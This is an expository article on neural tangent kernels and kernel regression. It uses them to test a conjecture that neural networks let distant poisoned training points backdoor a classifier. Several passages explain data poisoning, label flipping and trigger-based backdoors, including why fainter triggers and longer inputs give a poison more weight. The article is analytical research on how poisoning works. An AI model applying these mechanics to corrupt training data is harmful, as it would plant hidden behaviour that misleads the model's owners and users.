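# How distant training points influence neural network predictions, and what this means for data poisoning

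## Kernels, wide networks and poisoned training data

A machine-learning model learns from examples, usually pairs of an input (such as an image, an email or a program file) and a label giving the right answer. Developers often collect these examples from public websites or large numbers of contributors, and an outsider can sometimes slip in their own. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data in this way to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled software that generated signatures for computer worms. It adds that an attacker of modest means could now control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

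How much harm a small fraction of poisoned examples can do depends on how far the effect of each one spreads. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, a bad example affects only inputs that have no closer neighbour. It is less obvious whether a bad example can change a neural network's predictions on inputs that look nothing like it. One useful theoretical result is that a very wide network, trained in a standard way, makes exactly the same predictions as kernel regression, an older and simpler method. In kernel regression, one can write down what each training example contributes to each prediction.

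### Kernel regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that scores how strongly two inputs are tied together in a model's predictions. In the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin build it from features: describe each input by a list of numbers φ(x), and take the inner product of the two lists. If the features are simply the raw input values, the result is the linear kernel, x·x′. Two other common choices depend only on the distance between the inputs:

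- the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²)
- the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖ / σ)

Both equal 1 when the inputs coincide and fall towards zero as the inputs move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kernels that behave this way are called local. The linear kernel is not local, because doubling x′ doubles the score, however far x′ is from x.

Suppose there are n training inputs, together called X, with numerical labels y, say +1 for "deer" and −1 for "truck". Let K be the n-by-n table of kernel values between the training inputs, and let k(x, X) be the row of n kernel values between a new input x and each of them. Kernel regression then predicts

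f(x) = k(x, X) (K + λI)⁻¹ y

where I is the identity matrix. The number λ, called the ridge, is a penalty that stops the method from fitting every training label exactly. With λ = 0, and provided K has an inverse, the prediction at each training input equals its label.

The part of the formula before y is a row of n numbers, w₁(x) to wₙ(x), so the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels: f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + wₙ(x)yₙ. The weights depend on the new input x and all the training inputs, but not on the labels. Changing the label of example i from −1 to +1 therefore adds exactly 2wᵢ(x) to the prediction at x.

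A training example's weight differs from its kernel value because the inverse matrix corrects for overlap among the training examples. For example, suppose a Laplace kernel with σ = 1 and no ridge is used to predict at 2 from training inputs at 0 and 1 on a line. The kernel values are about 0.14 for the example at 0 and 0.37 for the example at 1, but the weights are 0 and 0.37. The nearer example removes all of the farther one's influence, so relabelling the farther one would not change the prediction. If the nearer example is deleted, the farther one's weight rises from 0 to 0.14.

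### From gradient descent to a fixed kernel

A neural network computes an output f(x; θ) from an input x and a long list of adjustable parameters θ. Gradient descent trains it by repeatedly nudging θ in the direction that most reduces the error on the training examples. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that a kernel governs this process. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs:

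Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩

The gradient ∇f(x; θ) describes how the output at x changes with a small change in each parameter. A small training step that raises the output at x′ moves θ along ∇f(x′; θ), which shifts the output at x by an amount proportional to Θ(x, x′). The NTK therefore measures how much learning from x′ changes the output at x, and its definition does not include the distance between the two points.

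*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) explains how this leads to kernel regression when the training error is the squared loss, ½ Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)².

1. Make the training steps infinitely small, so that θ moves smoothly. Its velocity is −Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ; θ), which means that every training example pulls on the parameters in proportion to its current error.
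2. Let u be the vector of outputs on the training inputs. By the chain rule, du/dt = −H(t)(u − y), where H(t) is the table of NTK values between training inputs at time t. This holds for a network of any width, but H(t) generally changes as θ changes.
3. Let the hidden layers grow without limit. Jacot and colleagues proved that the NTK of a randomly initialised network then converges to a definite kernel, which depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters. They also proved that it stays constant during training. Each hidden neuron changes less and less as the layer widens, while the combined effect of all the small changes on the output remains substantial.
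4. With H(t) constant at some H*, the equation for u is linear, and the training errors die away exponentially if H* has an inverse. The output at a new input x follows df(x)/dt = −k(x, X)(u − y), where k is now the limiting NTK. For a network whose output starts at zero, running this to the end gives f(x) = k(x, X)(H*)⁻¹y.

The last expression is the kernel regression formula with the NTK as its kernel and a ridge of zero. A network with random starting parameters does not start at zero output, so its final prediction has an extra random term. This term averages to zero over many initialisations and vanishes on the training inputs. Arora and colleagues suppressed it by multiplying the network's output by a small constant. They then proved a finite-width result for networks with the common ReLU nonlinearity, max(0, z). If the layers are wide enough, the fully trained network and the kernel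 formula agree to within any chosen tolerance, with high probability, on a test input of length one. In their earlier proof, Jacot and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one after another and covered only a finite training time.

An equivalent description uses the network's parameters. *Neural Tangents* (2019), which presents a software library for infinitely wide networks, explains that during training, a wide network stays close to its first-order Taylor expansion around its starting parameters. This expansion is linear in the parameters θ, and kernel regression describes exactly the models that are linear in their parameters.

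### How far real networks follow the kernel

Real networks have finite width, so they match this picture only approximately. In place of the fixed kernel, they have the empirical NTK, which is the same inner product of gradients computed for an actual network at given weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the kernel matrix depends on the chosen training points, the current parameters and the network's parametrisation. The kernel also changes during training. Jacot and colleagues plotted it for small four-layer networks before training and after 200 steps. Its values had visibly increased at a width of 500 neurons but had hardly changed at 10,000.

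The difference also shows up in accuracy. Arora and colleagues compared convolutional networks with the exact kernels of their infinitely wide versions on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their best kernel classified 77.4% of test images correctly, against 82.9% for the network of the same design. For a plain three-layer design, however, the kernel was more accurate, at 64.5% against 60.0%.

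Feature learning explains these gaps. Under a fixed kernel, the features that define similarity between inputs come from the random starting weights and don't change during training. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes a very wide network as a fixed feature extractor. In a finite network, the features adapt to the data, which is why Roberts, Yaida and Hanin write in their textbook that finite-width networks are not kernel methods.

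Width alone does not determine whether a network's training resembles kernel regression or learns new features. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) cites work in which the outcome depends on the scale of the initial weights and the parametrisation. One parametrisation, μP, preserves feature learning even at infinite width. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also qualifies the common claim that the NTK setting involves no feature learning, because a well-known comparison behind that claim concerns linear networks with one hidden layer.

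A theorem about the infinite-width NTK therefore applies strictly to an idealised network and is only a guide to a real one. The empirical NTK at the trained weights is usually a closer guide, but it describes only how the network would respond to a small further training step and leaves out how the network reached those weights.

### Three meanings of "distant"

Whether a poisoned example is far from a test input depends on how we measure distance. The simplest measure is distance in input space, ‖x − x′‖, which compares two images pixel by pixel. The Laplace and Gaussian kernels depend only on this distance.

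That single number combines a difference in length (or norm) with a difference in angle. If α is the angle between the two inputs,

‖x − x′‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖x′‖² − 2‖x‖‖x′‖ cos α

Two images, treated as vectors, can be far apart because they differ in length or because they point in different directions. Doubling every pixel value of an image, for example, doubles its length without changing its direction. A kernel may treat these two kinds of distance very differently. Ordinary data points often differ mainly in direction. Jacot and colleagues note that centred data points in high dimensions tend to have roughly the same length. An attacker who writes their own examples can give them other lengths.

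Difference in meaning is also distinct from difference in text. NIST gives the example of a forbidden word typed normally and the same word drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. The semantic distance between the two prompts is zero, although their text has little in common. Conversely, adding a single "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning while barely changing its text.

### Kinds of poisoning

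NIST classifies poisoning attacks mainly by the attacker's goal. Availability poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy. In an early case, researchers trained a spam filter on spam messages filled with words from legitimate mail, which led it to block genuine messages. Targeted poisoning aims at one chosen test input or a small group of them. For example, an intruder who wants a face-recognition system to accept a particular photograph might add several near copies of it to the training data under an employee's name.

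A backdoor makes a model give the attacker's chosen output whenever the input contains a trigger, and leaves its other predictions unchanged so the owner won't notice. In *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, Hayase and Oh (2022) used a faint striped pattern as one trigger, to try to make a network classify any truck image with that pattern as a deer. The usual measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of test inputs with the trigger that receive the attacker's label.

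Label flipping is a technique that can serve any of these goals. The attacker changes a training label but not the input. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) cites spam filtering, where relabelling a small fraction of spam as legitimate mail significantly reduced detection. According to NIST, flipping labels to ruin overall accuracy may take a large percentage of poisoned samples, but several mislabelled samples can be enough to change a targeted prediction.

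Sources define data poisoning differently. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, while Hayase and Oh reserve "data poisoning" for attacks on accuracy. NIST uses the term more broadly to cover all of these attacks.

The goals also differ in how far the poison's influence must reach. Someone attacking a single test input can place the poison right beside it, which works even on a very local model. The inputs that carry a backdoor trigger may be scattered over the whole range of the data, so a backdoor built from one or two examples has to affect predictions far from those examples.

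### The conjecture

Hayase and Oh conjectured that the neural tangent kernel (NTK), and hence a neural network, gives more influence to more distant training points, whereas the Laplace kernel gives more to nearby ones. They argued that few-shot backdoor attacks, including their own successful ones, exploit the influence of distant points.

The claim about the Laplace kernel is easy to accept. As the bandwidth σ shrinks to zero, regression with that kernel turns into the nearest-neighbour rule, under which a poisoned example has no effect outside its own neighbourhood. The claim about neural networks depends on more steps. Hayase and Oh supported it with plots of the kernel of an infinitely wide three-layer ReLU network and with a toy dataset in three dimensions, but they designed their image attacks with the empirical NTK of a trained, finite network. The plots also show only kernel values,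 and a training point can have a positive kernel value but no weight in the prediction, as in the example with two points on a line. Even a point with some weight yields a working backdoor only if it shifts the output enough to change the predicted class on most inputs that carry the trigger.

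## How neural kernels weigh distance, from their formulas

The conjecture starts from the claim that the NTK grows as two inputs move apart. For a network with one hidden layer, the infinite-width NTK has a short closed formula, so the claim is easy to check. It is only partly right, because the kernel grows as an input gets longer but shrinks as the angle between the inputs widens, and either change can increase the distance between them.

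### The kernel of a two-layer ReLU network

Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, study the network

f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x)

It has m hidden neurons. Neuron j has a vector of incoming weights wⱼ and one outgoing weight vⱼ, all of which start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. There are no biases, the constants that many networks add to each neuron's input. Theorists usually call this a two-layer network, because it has two layers of weights. As m grows without limit, its NTK becomes

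K(x, x′) = ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ [u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u)]

where u is the cosine of the angle between x and x′, and

κ₀(u) = (π − arccos u) / π

κ₁(u) = [u (π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)] / π

The bracket has two terms because the network has two sets of weights, the incoming weights wⱼ and the outgoing weights vⱼ. A ReLU neuron is active on an input x if wⱼ·x is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. A small change to wⱼ alters the network's output at x only if neuron j is active there, so the incoming weights contribute to the kernel only through neurons that are active on both inputs. Of the neurons active on x, a fraction κ₀(u) is also active on x′. This fraction is 1 for inputs that point the same way, one half for perpendicular inputs and 0 for opposite ones. The κ₁ term comes from the outgoing weights. The gradient with respect to vⱼ is proportional to the neuron's activation, and ‖x‖‖x′‖κ₁(u) is the average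 product of the activations on the two inputs, scaled so that κ₁(1) = 1.

The lengths of the inputs appear only in the factor ‖x‖‖x′‖. Multiplying one input by a positive number s therefore multiplies the kernel by s, so the kernel is homogeneous of order 1. The distance ‖x − x′‖ does not appear in the formula.

### Moving one input away

Let e₁ and e₂ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Keep one input at e₁ and slide the other along the line e₁ + x·e₂, so that x is the distance between them. The second input has length √(1 + x²), and the angle between the two is arctan x. For x ≥ 0 the formula reduces to

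K = 2 − (2/π) arctan x + x/π

The kernel equals 2 when the inputs coincide. It falls to a minimum of 1.82 at x = 1, where the angle is 45 degrees, then rises because the increasing length outweighs the widening angle. It returns to 2 near x = 2.3 and reaches 4.25 at x = 10. As x grows, arctan x approaches π/2 and the curve approaches the line 1 + x/π, which rises without limit at a slope of about 0.32.

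The kernel has no such dip along the ray from the origin through e₁. The angle between e₁ and y·e₁ is zero for every positive y, so the kernel equals 2y.

The NTK is larger for more distant points only along some lines. The origin and the point 2e₁ both lie at distance 1 from e₁, but their kernel values with e₁ are 0 and 4. For an input on the opposite ray, −y·e₁, the value is 0 however large y is, because no neuron is active on both e₁ and −y·e₁.

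### Dividing out the length

Part of this growth has nothing to do with how similarly the network treats the two inputs. A long input has a long gradient vector, and its inner product with almost anything is large. To remove this effect, divide the kernel by the square root of the two inputs' own kernel values:

K(x, x′) / √(K(x, x) K(x′, x′))

For the two-layer kernel, K(x, x) = 2‖x‖², so the normalized kernel is [u κ₀(u) + κ₁(u)] / 2, which is the cosine of the angle between the two gradient vectors. The Laplace kernel needs no normalization because its K(x, x) is always 1. The table gives values along the line e₁ + x·e₂, with a Laplace kernel of bandwidth σ = 6.33 for comparison.

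| Distance x | Angle between inputs | Two-layer NTK | NTK after division | Laplace, σ = 6.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 84° | 4.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 89° | 32.8 | 0.16 | about 10⁻⁷ |

The undivided kernel determines how much a small training step on x′ changes the output at x. On this line, the same error and step size change the output more when x′ is far out. The divided kernel measures how well the two gradients line up, regardless of their size. It falls with distance and then levels off near 0.16, because the angle between the inputs can't exceed 90 degrees on this line.

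The divided NTK and the Laplace kernel differ most at long range. At x = 100, the divided NTK is about a million times larger, but the Laplace kernel is larger until x is just under 10. Along the ray y·e₁, the divided NTK stays at exactly 1, while the Laplace kernel decreases on both sides of y = 1.

A training point's influence also depends on the training points' own kernel values, which grow with length too, so neither version equals that influence. The input at x = 10, for example, has a kernel value of 4.25 with e₁ but 202 with itself.

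### The three-layer curves behind the conjecture

Hayase and Oh plotted the infinite-width neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a three-layer ReLU network along the same two paths. They compared it with a Laplace kernel whose bandwidth, σ ≈ 6.33, was chosen to match the NTK closely around x = 0 on the sideways path. Along the ray, the NTK rises steadily, while the Laplace kernel peaks at y = 1. On the sideways path, the two kernels agree near x = 0 but separate quickly, as the NTK approaches slanted straight lines on both sides and the Laplace kernel falls towards zero.

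The two-layer formula reproduces all of these features, and adding a layer changes the kernel's values more than its overall shape. *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) gives the recursion for deeper networks, in which each further layer applies κ₁ to the cosine again. With two hidden layers and no biases, the kernel is 3, 2.53 and 7.91 at x = 0, 1 and 10. When normalized by its values for each input paired with itself, it levels off near 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the two-layer formula.

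The recursion implies that near x = 0, the divided kernel of a bias-free network with k hidden layers falls like 1 − kx/(2π), as does a Laplace kernel with bandwidth σ = 2π/k. This gives σ ≈ 6.28 for one hidden layer and σ ≈ 3.14 for two, so the fitted value of 6.33 is close to the one-layer value. The difference may come from counting the input as a layer, from biases or from fitting over a range of x, but the table above is still a reasonable substitute for the published curves.

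The plots show that the NTK is unbounded, that the Laplace kernel is bounded, and that the NTK eventually grows along these two paths. These findings are narrower than the conjecture that Hayase and Oh present the plots as confirming. Both paths start at a point of length 1 and lead outwards, so length increases along them while the angle stays at or below 90 degrees.

### Equal function spaces on the unit sphere

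If all inputs have length 1, they lie on the unit sphere, and the growth with length disappears. The two kernels are then closely related through their function spaces. Every kernel has a set of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains the weighted sums of the functions k(·, x′) and the limits of such sums. Each function in the space has a norm, which measures its complexity as that kernel defines it. Kernel regression with a ridge of zero gives the function with the smallest norm among those in the space that fit the training labels exactly.

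Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020), in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, decomposed both kernels into spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of the sine waves in a Fourier series. Each frequency k has a coefficient λₖ, and how fast these coefficients shrink as k grows determines which functions belong to the kernel's function space. For inputs with d coordinates, the coefficients of the Laplace kernel shrink like k⁻ᵈ. Those of a two-layer ReLU NTK with biases shrink at the same rate, and those of deeper networks shrink no faster. The Laplace kernel therefore has the same function space as the two-layer NTK, and the space of any deeper NTK is at least as large. Chen and Xu proved that the spaces are equal at every depth.

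Bietti and Mairal found that, without biases, the two-layer kernel has a coefficient of zero at every odd frequency from 3 upwards, which excludes many functions from its space. This happens because max(0, z) equals |z|/2 + z/2. The first term can only produce functions with the same value at x and −x, and the second can only produce linear functions.

Because the spaces are equal, the two methods learn at similar speeds. Geifman and colleagues point out that gradient descent needs on the order of kᵈ steps to learn a pattern of frequency k with either kernel, whereas with a Gaussian kernel the number of steps grows exponentially in k. This explains an earlier experiment in which neural networks and the Laplace kernel took similar numbers of steps to fit randomly mislabelled data. Both methods can fit sharp local exceptions, including wrong labels, about equally easily.

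Kernels that generate the same space of functions can still treat distant points differently. Chen and Xu's theorem holds for a Laplace kernel of any bandwidth σ, which sets how quickly the kernel's value falls with distance. For two opposite points on the unit sphere, which are a distance of 2 apart, the value is 0.73 when σ = 6.33 and about two billionths when σ = 0.1. Kernels that share a function space also have norms that agree only up to constant factors, so methods using them can choose different functions to fit the same training labels.

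In their proof, Chen and Xu write each kernel as a power series in u and show that the Laplace kernel's coefficients shrink like n^(−3/2), while the NTK's shrink at least that fast. These rates depend on where the kernels are not smooth. For the Laplace kernel this is u = 1, where the two inputs coincide, and for the NTK u = −1 can matter too. Both kernels have a sharp peak at zero distance and fall in proportion to distance near that point, whereas a Gaussian kernel has a rounded top. The shared function space reflects the sharp peak, and we can infer very little from it about the kernels' values at large distances.

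On the sphere, the Laplace kernel with σ = 6.33 decays more slowly with distance than the divided two-layer NTK without biases. For perpendicular inputs, the Laplace kernel is 0.80 and the NTK is 0.16. For opposite inputs, they are 0.73 and 0. The gap shrinks if one may also rescale the Laplace kernel and add a constant to it. Geifman and colleagues did this for a six-layer network and obtained curves that nearly coincide. Even so, matching two kernels at short range does not guarantee that they match at long range, and the NTK need not have the longer reach.

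The theorem also depends on the activation function, the nonlinearity that each neuron applies. *Beyond ReLU* (Holzmüller and Schölpple, 2025) works out the function spaces that the kernels generate for activations that are smooth everywhere except possibly at zero. In the usual cases, the space depends on how smooth the activation is at zero, not on the depth of the network. LeakyReLU and SELU have a kink like ReLU's and share its space. GELU and tanh are smooth everywhere, and their kernels generate much smaller spaces containing only very smooth functions. This matters for the conjecture because the network in Hayase and Oh's main image experiments used GELU, so the equivalence with the Laplace kernel would not cover it even if it were fully connected.

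### Why the kernels part off the sphere

For two inputs of length 1, ‖x − x′‖² = 2(1 − u), so any kernel that depends on distance can be rewritten in terms of angle, and vice versa. When input lengths vary, distance and angle no longer determine each other. The Laplace kernel depends only on the difference x − x′, so shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The NTK of a fully connected network depends on the two lengths and the angle, so rotating both inputs about the origin leaves it unchanged, but shifting them does not.

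Geifman and colleagues proved that the bias-free ReLU NTK is homogeneous of order 1 at every depth. Biases that start at zero add a term that depends only on the angle between the inputs. For one hidden layer this term is β²(1 + κ₀(u)), where β sets the scale of the biases, so it never exceeds 2β². The total kernel still grows without bound as the inputs lengthen. Plain ReLU layers produce this growth, and layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, can remove it.

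Growth with length does not require a neural network. Geifman and colleagues built a homogeneous version of the Laplace kernel,

‖x‖ ‖x′‖ exp(−c √(1 − u))

which has the Laplace kernel's dependence on angle and the NTK's dependence on length. Its values along the ray y·e₁ rise in a straight line, just as the NTK's do. The contrast in Hayase and Oh's plots is thus mainly one between homogeneous kernels and kernels of distance. A test of whether neural kernels are special in some further way would need to use this homogeneous Laplace kernel as the comparison.

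On ordinary prediction tasks, the choice of kernel makes little difference. Geifman and colleagues reported average accuracies on 90 small datasets of 81.1% for the Laplace kernel, 81.7% for its homogeneous version and 82.0% for the NTK, with the NTK figure taken from an earlier study. They also built image kernels for CIFAR-10 by applying a simple kernel repeatedly to small patches. The version based on the homogeneous Laplace kernel classified 65.2% of images correctly, against 66.4% for the convolutional NTK. These comparisons are only weak evidence about poisoning, because standard datasets seldom contain inputs of the extreme lengths at which the kernels differ most, while an attacker's examples can.

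One similarity still holds off the sphere. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates of a Class of Neural-Network Related Kernel*, showed that the coefficients of the ReLU NTK shrink at the same rate on fairly general regions of space as on the whole sphere. Their proof maps the region onto part of a sphere and treats the remaining length factor as a rescaling, which doesn't change the rate if the factor stays between two positive bounds. The result therefore describes the fine detail that the kernel can represent, but not the growth with length that the conjecture relies on.

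### Networks of unlimited depth

So far the angular part of the kernel has come from shallow ReLU networks. Other depths and activations can push it towards extreme locality or remove locality altogether. In *Wide and Deep Neural Networks Achieve Optimality for Classification*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2022) analysed the limit in which width goes to infinity first and depth afterwards.

Their setting is quite restrictive:

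- The networks are fully connected and have no biases.
- All inputs have length 1 and no negative coordinates, so no two of them are more than 90 degrees apart.
- The predictor is kernel regression with the NTK, without the random starting output of an actual network.
- Only the sign of the prediction counts, since the output itself may shrink to zero as layers accumulate.

Under these assumptions, the outcome depends mainly on the average A of the activation φ(z) and the average A′ of its slope φ′(z), where z is a standard normal variable.

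If A and A′ are both zero, as they are for φ(z) = (z² − 1)/√2, an infinitely wide neural network trained in the standard way becomes the 1-nearest-neighbour rule, which is as local as a classifier can be. Each layer increases the kernel value of the nearest training example relative to all the others, until that example alone decides the prediction.

If A is zero and A′ is not, the kernel approaches a singular kernel, R(r)/r^α, where r is the distance between the inputs and R is a bounded function, so its value goes to infinity as r goes to zero. The exponent α depends on the activation. When α is larger than the dimension of the data, the classifier behaves much like a weighted nearest-neighbour method, and when α is smaller, distant examples collectively dominate. When the two are equal, the classifier's error approaches the lowest possible rate as the number of training examples grows.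 This property is called consistency, as in the title of the journal version, *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification* (2023). For two-dimensional data, a simple cubic polynomial can be used as the activation to achieve it.

If A is not zero, the result is generally a majority vote, with every test input receiving whichever label is more common in the training set. This case includes ReLU, whose kernel value for any two different inputs approaches one quarter of an input's value with itself as depth increases, whether the two inputs are nearly identical or perpendicular. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not fully resolve one borderline class of activations, but every member studied so far, including ReLU, also gives a majority vote.

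In the ReLU case, after rescaling, the kernel matrix for n different training inputs has 1 on the diagonal and ¼ everywhere else, and the kernel value between a new test input and each training input is also ¼. The regression formula then gives every training example the same weight, 1/(n + 3), regardless of distance. A poisoned example affects every prediction, but with 1,000 training examples and labels of ±1, flipping its label moves each prediction by only 2/1,003, or about 0.002. This changes the predicted class only if the prediction was already that close to zero. Long-range influence is therefore not enough for a strong attack, because the clean examples may have it too.

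This classification shows that not all neural kernels favour distant points, but it is harder to apply to networks used in practice. The ReLU kernel's value for perpendicular inputs is 0.16 times its value for identical inputs with one hidden layer, and 0.23 times with two. These ratios are not far from the limit of a quarter, but nearby inputs still have much higher kernel values. Majority voting appears only once the peak at zero distance has become infinitely narrow. The results also assume that all inputs have length 1, so they don't cover how the kernel grows with input length.

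### Predictions far from the training data

Homogeneity also affects predictions at distant test inputs. A kernel regression prediction is a sum of the values k(x, xᵢ), each multiplied by a coefficient that does not depend on x. With a bias-free ReLU NTK, multiplying x by a positive number s multiplies every term by s, so the prediction is linear along each ray from the origin. With a Laplace kernel, every term shrinks toward zero as x moves away from the training points, and so does the prediction.

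Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that when two-layer ReLU networks are trained in the infinite-width regime, the slope of the prediction along any ray from the origin approaches a constant, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t at distance t. They also trained finite networks of various depths and widths, and found that a straight line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in predictions along a ray just outside the range of the training data. This effect does not extend to activations in general. Tanh networks, for instance, extrapolated well only when the target was also a tanh function.

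A few training points can thus determine predictions at any distance. Xu and colleagues give an example in which the training set contains d mutually perpendicular inputs and their negatives (six points in three dimensions), with labels from a linear function. The infinitely wide two-layer network then reproduces that function exactly everywhere in d-dimensional space.

This reach is of limited use to a poisoner. With a bias-free ReLU kernel, a poisoned example that changes the prediction at x by δ changes the prediction at s·x by sδ, for any s > 0. But the clean prediction also grows by a factor of s. The sign of the total, and therefore the predicted class, is the same at every point on the ray from the origin through x, so an attack changes the predicted class either everywhere on that ray or nowhere on it.

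Linear extrapolation assumes that the test input is far from the origin. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) instead keeps the test input near the origin and moves the whole training set infinitely far away in one direction. In this limit, a two-layer ReLU network's prediction near the origin becomes a quadratic function. Every entry of the training inputs' kernel matrix approaches the same multiple of t², where t is the distance moved, so the inputs become indistinguishable under the kernel and Kim needs a vanishing ridge to invert the matrix. The training and test inputs are as far apart as in the linear case, and the predictions differ only because the NTK depends on where inputs lie relative to the origin.

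## From kernel value to influence on a prediction

In the earlier example with two points on a line, the farther training point had a nonzero kernel value but no influence on the prediction, because the nearer point cancelled it. Clean data can also increase a poisoned example's influence, and one formula describes both effects.

### Adding one point to a fitted model

Suppose kernel regression with no ridge has fitted n clean examples and predicts f(x). An attacker adds one example with input p and label yₚ, and we refit the model. The new predictions must still match every clean label, so they don't change at the clean training inputs. At p, the prediction must change by yₚ − f(p), which is the new point's residual under the old model.

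Kernel regression builds the change out of k(·, p), the kernel centred on the new point. That function alone would disturb the clean predictions, so the method subtracts the part that the clean examples can reproduce:

r(x, p) = k(x, p) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, p)

The subtracted term is what the model would predict at x if the clean inputs had the values of k(·, p) as their labels. The remainder r(x, p) is zero whenever x is a clean training input. Scaling it to fit the new label gives the exact change:

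change at x = [r(x, p) / r(p, p)] × (yₚ − f(p))

Hayase and Oh derive this from the rule for inverting a matrix after adding a row and a column. Geostatisticians know the same result from kriging, their name for predicting a quantity such as ore content at one place from measurements at others. In kriging, k is the covariance between two places, and r is the covariance that remains given the existing measurements. Chevalier and Ginsbourger (2012), in *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation*, prove the same update for any number of new points.

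The ratio r(x, p)/r(p, p) is the new example's weight in the enlarged training set, and it doesn't depend on any labels. Labels affect the change in prediction only through the residual, which is zero when the clean model already predicts the poisoned example's label, so adding that example changes nothing. With a ridge penalty λ, K + λI replaces K and the denominator becomes r(p, p) + λ.

In the two-point example, r(x, p) is zero because the nearer point accounts for the farther one's entire kernel value with the test input.

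The denominator can have the opposite effect. Suppose the kernel is linear and the clean inputs span every direction except that of a trigger. The attacker adds a clean image plus a faint trigger of strength ε, labelled with the opposite class. Then r(p, p) = ε², while r(x, p) = ε for every test input with a trigger of strength 1, so the weight is 1/ε. With ε = 0.1 and a residual of 2, the poisoned example moves the prediction for every such input by 20, however far the input is from the poisoned example.

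Hayase and Oh make a similar argument for kernels in general, using a first-order expansion around clean images. The numerator shrinks in proportion to the trigger's strength and the denominator in proportion to its square, so fainter triggers give stronger attacks. They use this to explain why their optimised poisons carry fainter triggers when fewer poisons are used. The expansion requires a smooth kernel. The infinite-width ReLU kernel is not smooth at zero distance, although the GELU network they attacked is smooth.

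A poison with a contradictory label right beside a clean example forces the model to change abruptly, which requires a function of very large norm. *MaxiMin Active Learning in Overparameterized Model Classes* (2019) shows that fitting a new point p raises the squared norm of the function by the squared residual at p divided by r(p, p), which is small near a clean example. A limit on the norm therefore bounds the poison's influence.

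### One training point on a ray

In the simplest case, there is one training point and no clean data. The training point is at distance s from the origin, and the test point is at distance x on the same ray. The bias-free two-layer NTK between them is 2xs, and the training point's kernel value with itself is 2s². If the model fits the label y exactly, its prediction at the test point is (x/s)·y. Along this ray, the model is therefore a straight line through the origin with slope y/s.

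| Training length s | Test length x | NTK value | NTK weight, exact fit | Laplace weight, σ = 6.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0.24 |

The two rows have the same distance and the same kernel values, but under the NTK their weights differ by a factor of 100. A training point far from the origin barely moves the prediction near the origin, even less than it would with the Laplace kernel, while a training point near the origin strongly moves a prediction far away. Any homogeneous kernel of order 1 behaves this way on a ray, including the linear kernel and the homogeneous Laplace kernel of Geifman and colleagues.

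However, a single gradient step of size η from zero output changes the prediction by η·2xs·y, which is 20ηy in both rows. If training continues, the weight of y in the prediction at time t is (x/s)(1 − e^(−2s²t)). The model learns the point at length 10 a hundred times faster than the point at length 1, but its effect levels off at a hundredth of the size. The rising curves in Hayase and Oh's plots therefore describe influence much better at the start of training than at the end.

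Length gives a poisoned example more influence when the model cannot fit both it and the clean examples it contradicts. Suppose a clean point at length 1 has the label −1 and a poisoned point at length 10 on the same ray has the label +1. No straight line through the origin fits both, so training settles on the least-squares slope, (10 − 1)/(100 + 1) ≈ 0.09. Because the slope is positive, the model assigns the clean point the attacker's class, and it would take ten such clean points to cancel the poison. Statisticians call this influence of extreme inputs leverage. A Laplace kernel would fit both labels and leave the clean point's class unchanged. The conjecture is right about this case, but the case requires several examples on almost the same ray and a network without biases.

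### Evenly spaced points on a line

Clean training points usually surround a test input, and they can remove the influence of more distant points. If b lies between a and c on a line, the distances add, so k(a, c) = k(a, b)k(b, c) for the Laplace kernel. With a clean training point at b, the leftover r(a, c) = k(a, c) − k(a, b)k(b, c) is therefore zero. On a line, a relabelled example affects predictions only as far as the nearest training point on each side.

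The same fact appears in the inverse kernel matrix, where only the diagonal and the entries for adjacent points are nonzero. *Stop Marginalizing My Dreams* (2026) derives this from the multiplication rule. *Scalable Stochastic Kriging with Markovian Covariances* (Ding and Zhang, 2018) describes a class of covariances for one-dimensional inputs with this property. Several of them, including the covariance of Brownian motion, do not fall to zero with distance.

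A cubic spline gives a less abrupt cut-off. The spline is the smooth curve, made of cubic pieces, that passes through all the labels with the least total squared curvature. Relabelling one point adds a spline that is zero at every other training point. Beyond the neighbouring points, this added spline repeats its shape from one gap to the next, multiplied by a fixed factor. Jarre (2025), in *Cubic spline functions revisited*, derives the factor for evenly spaced points as √3 − 2, or about −0.27, so the effect changes sign and shrinks by almost three quarters from each gap to the next.

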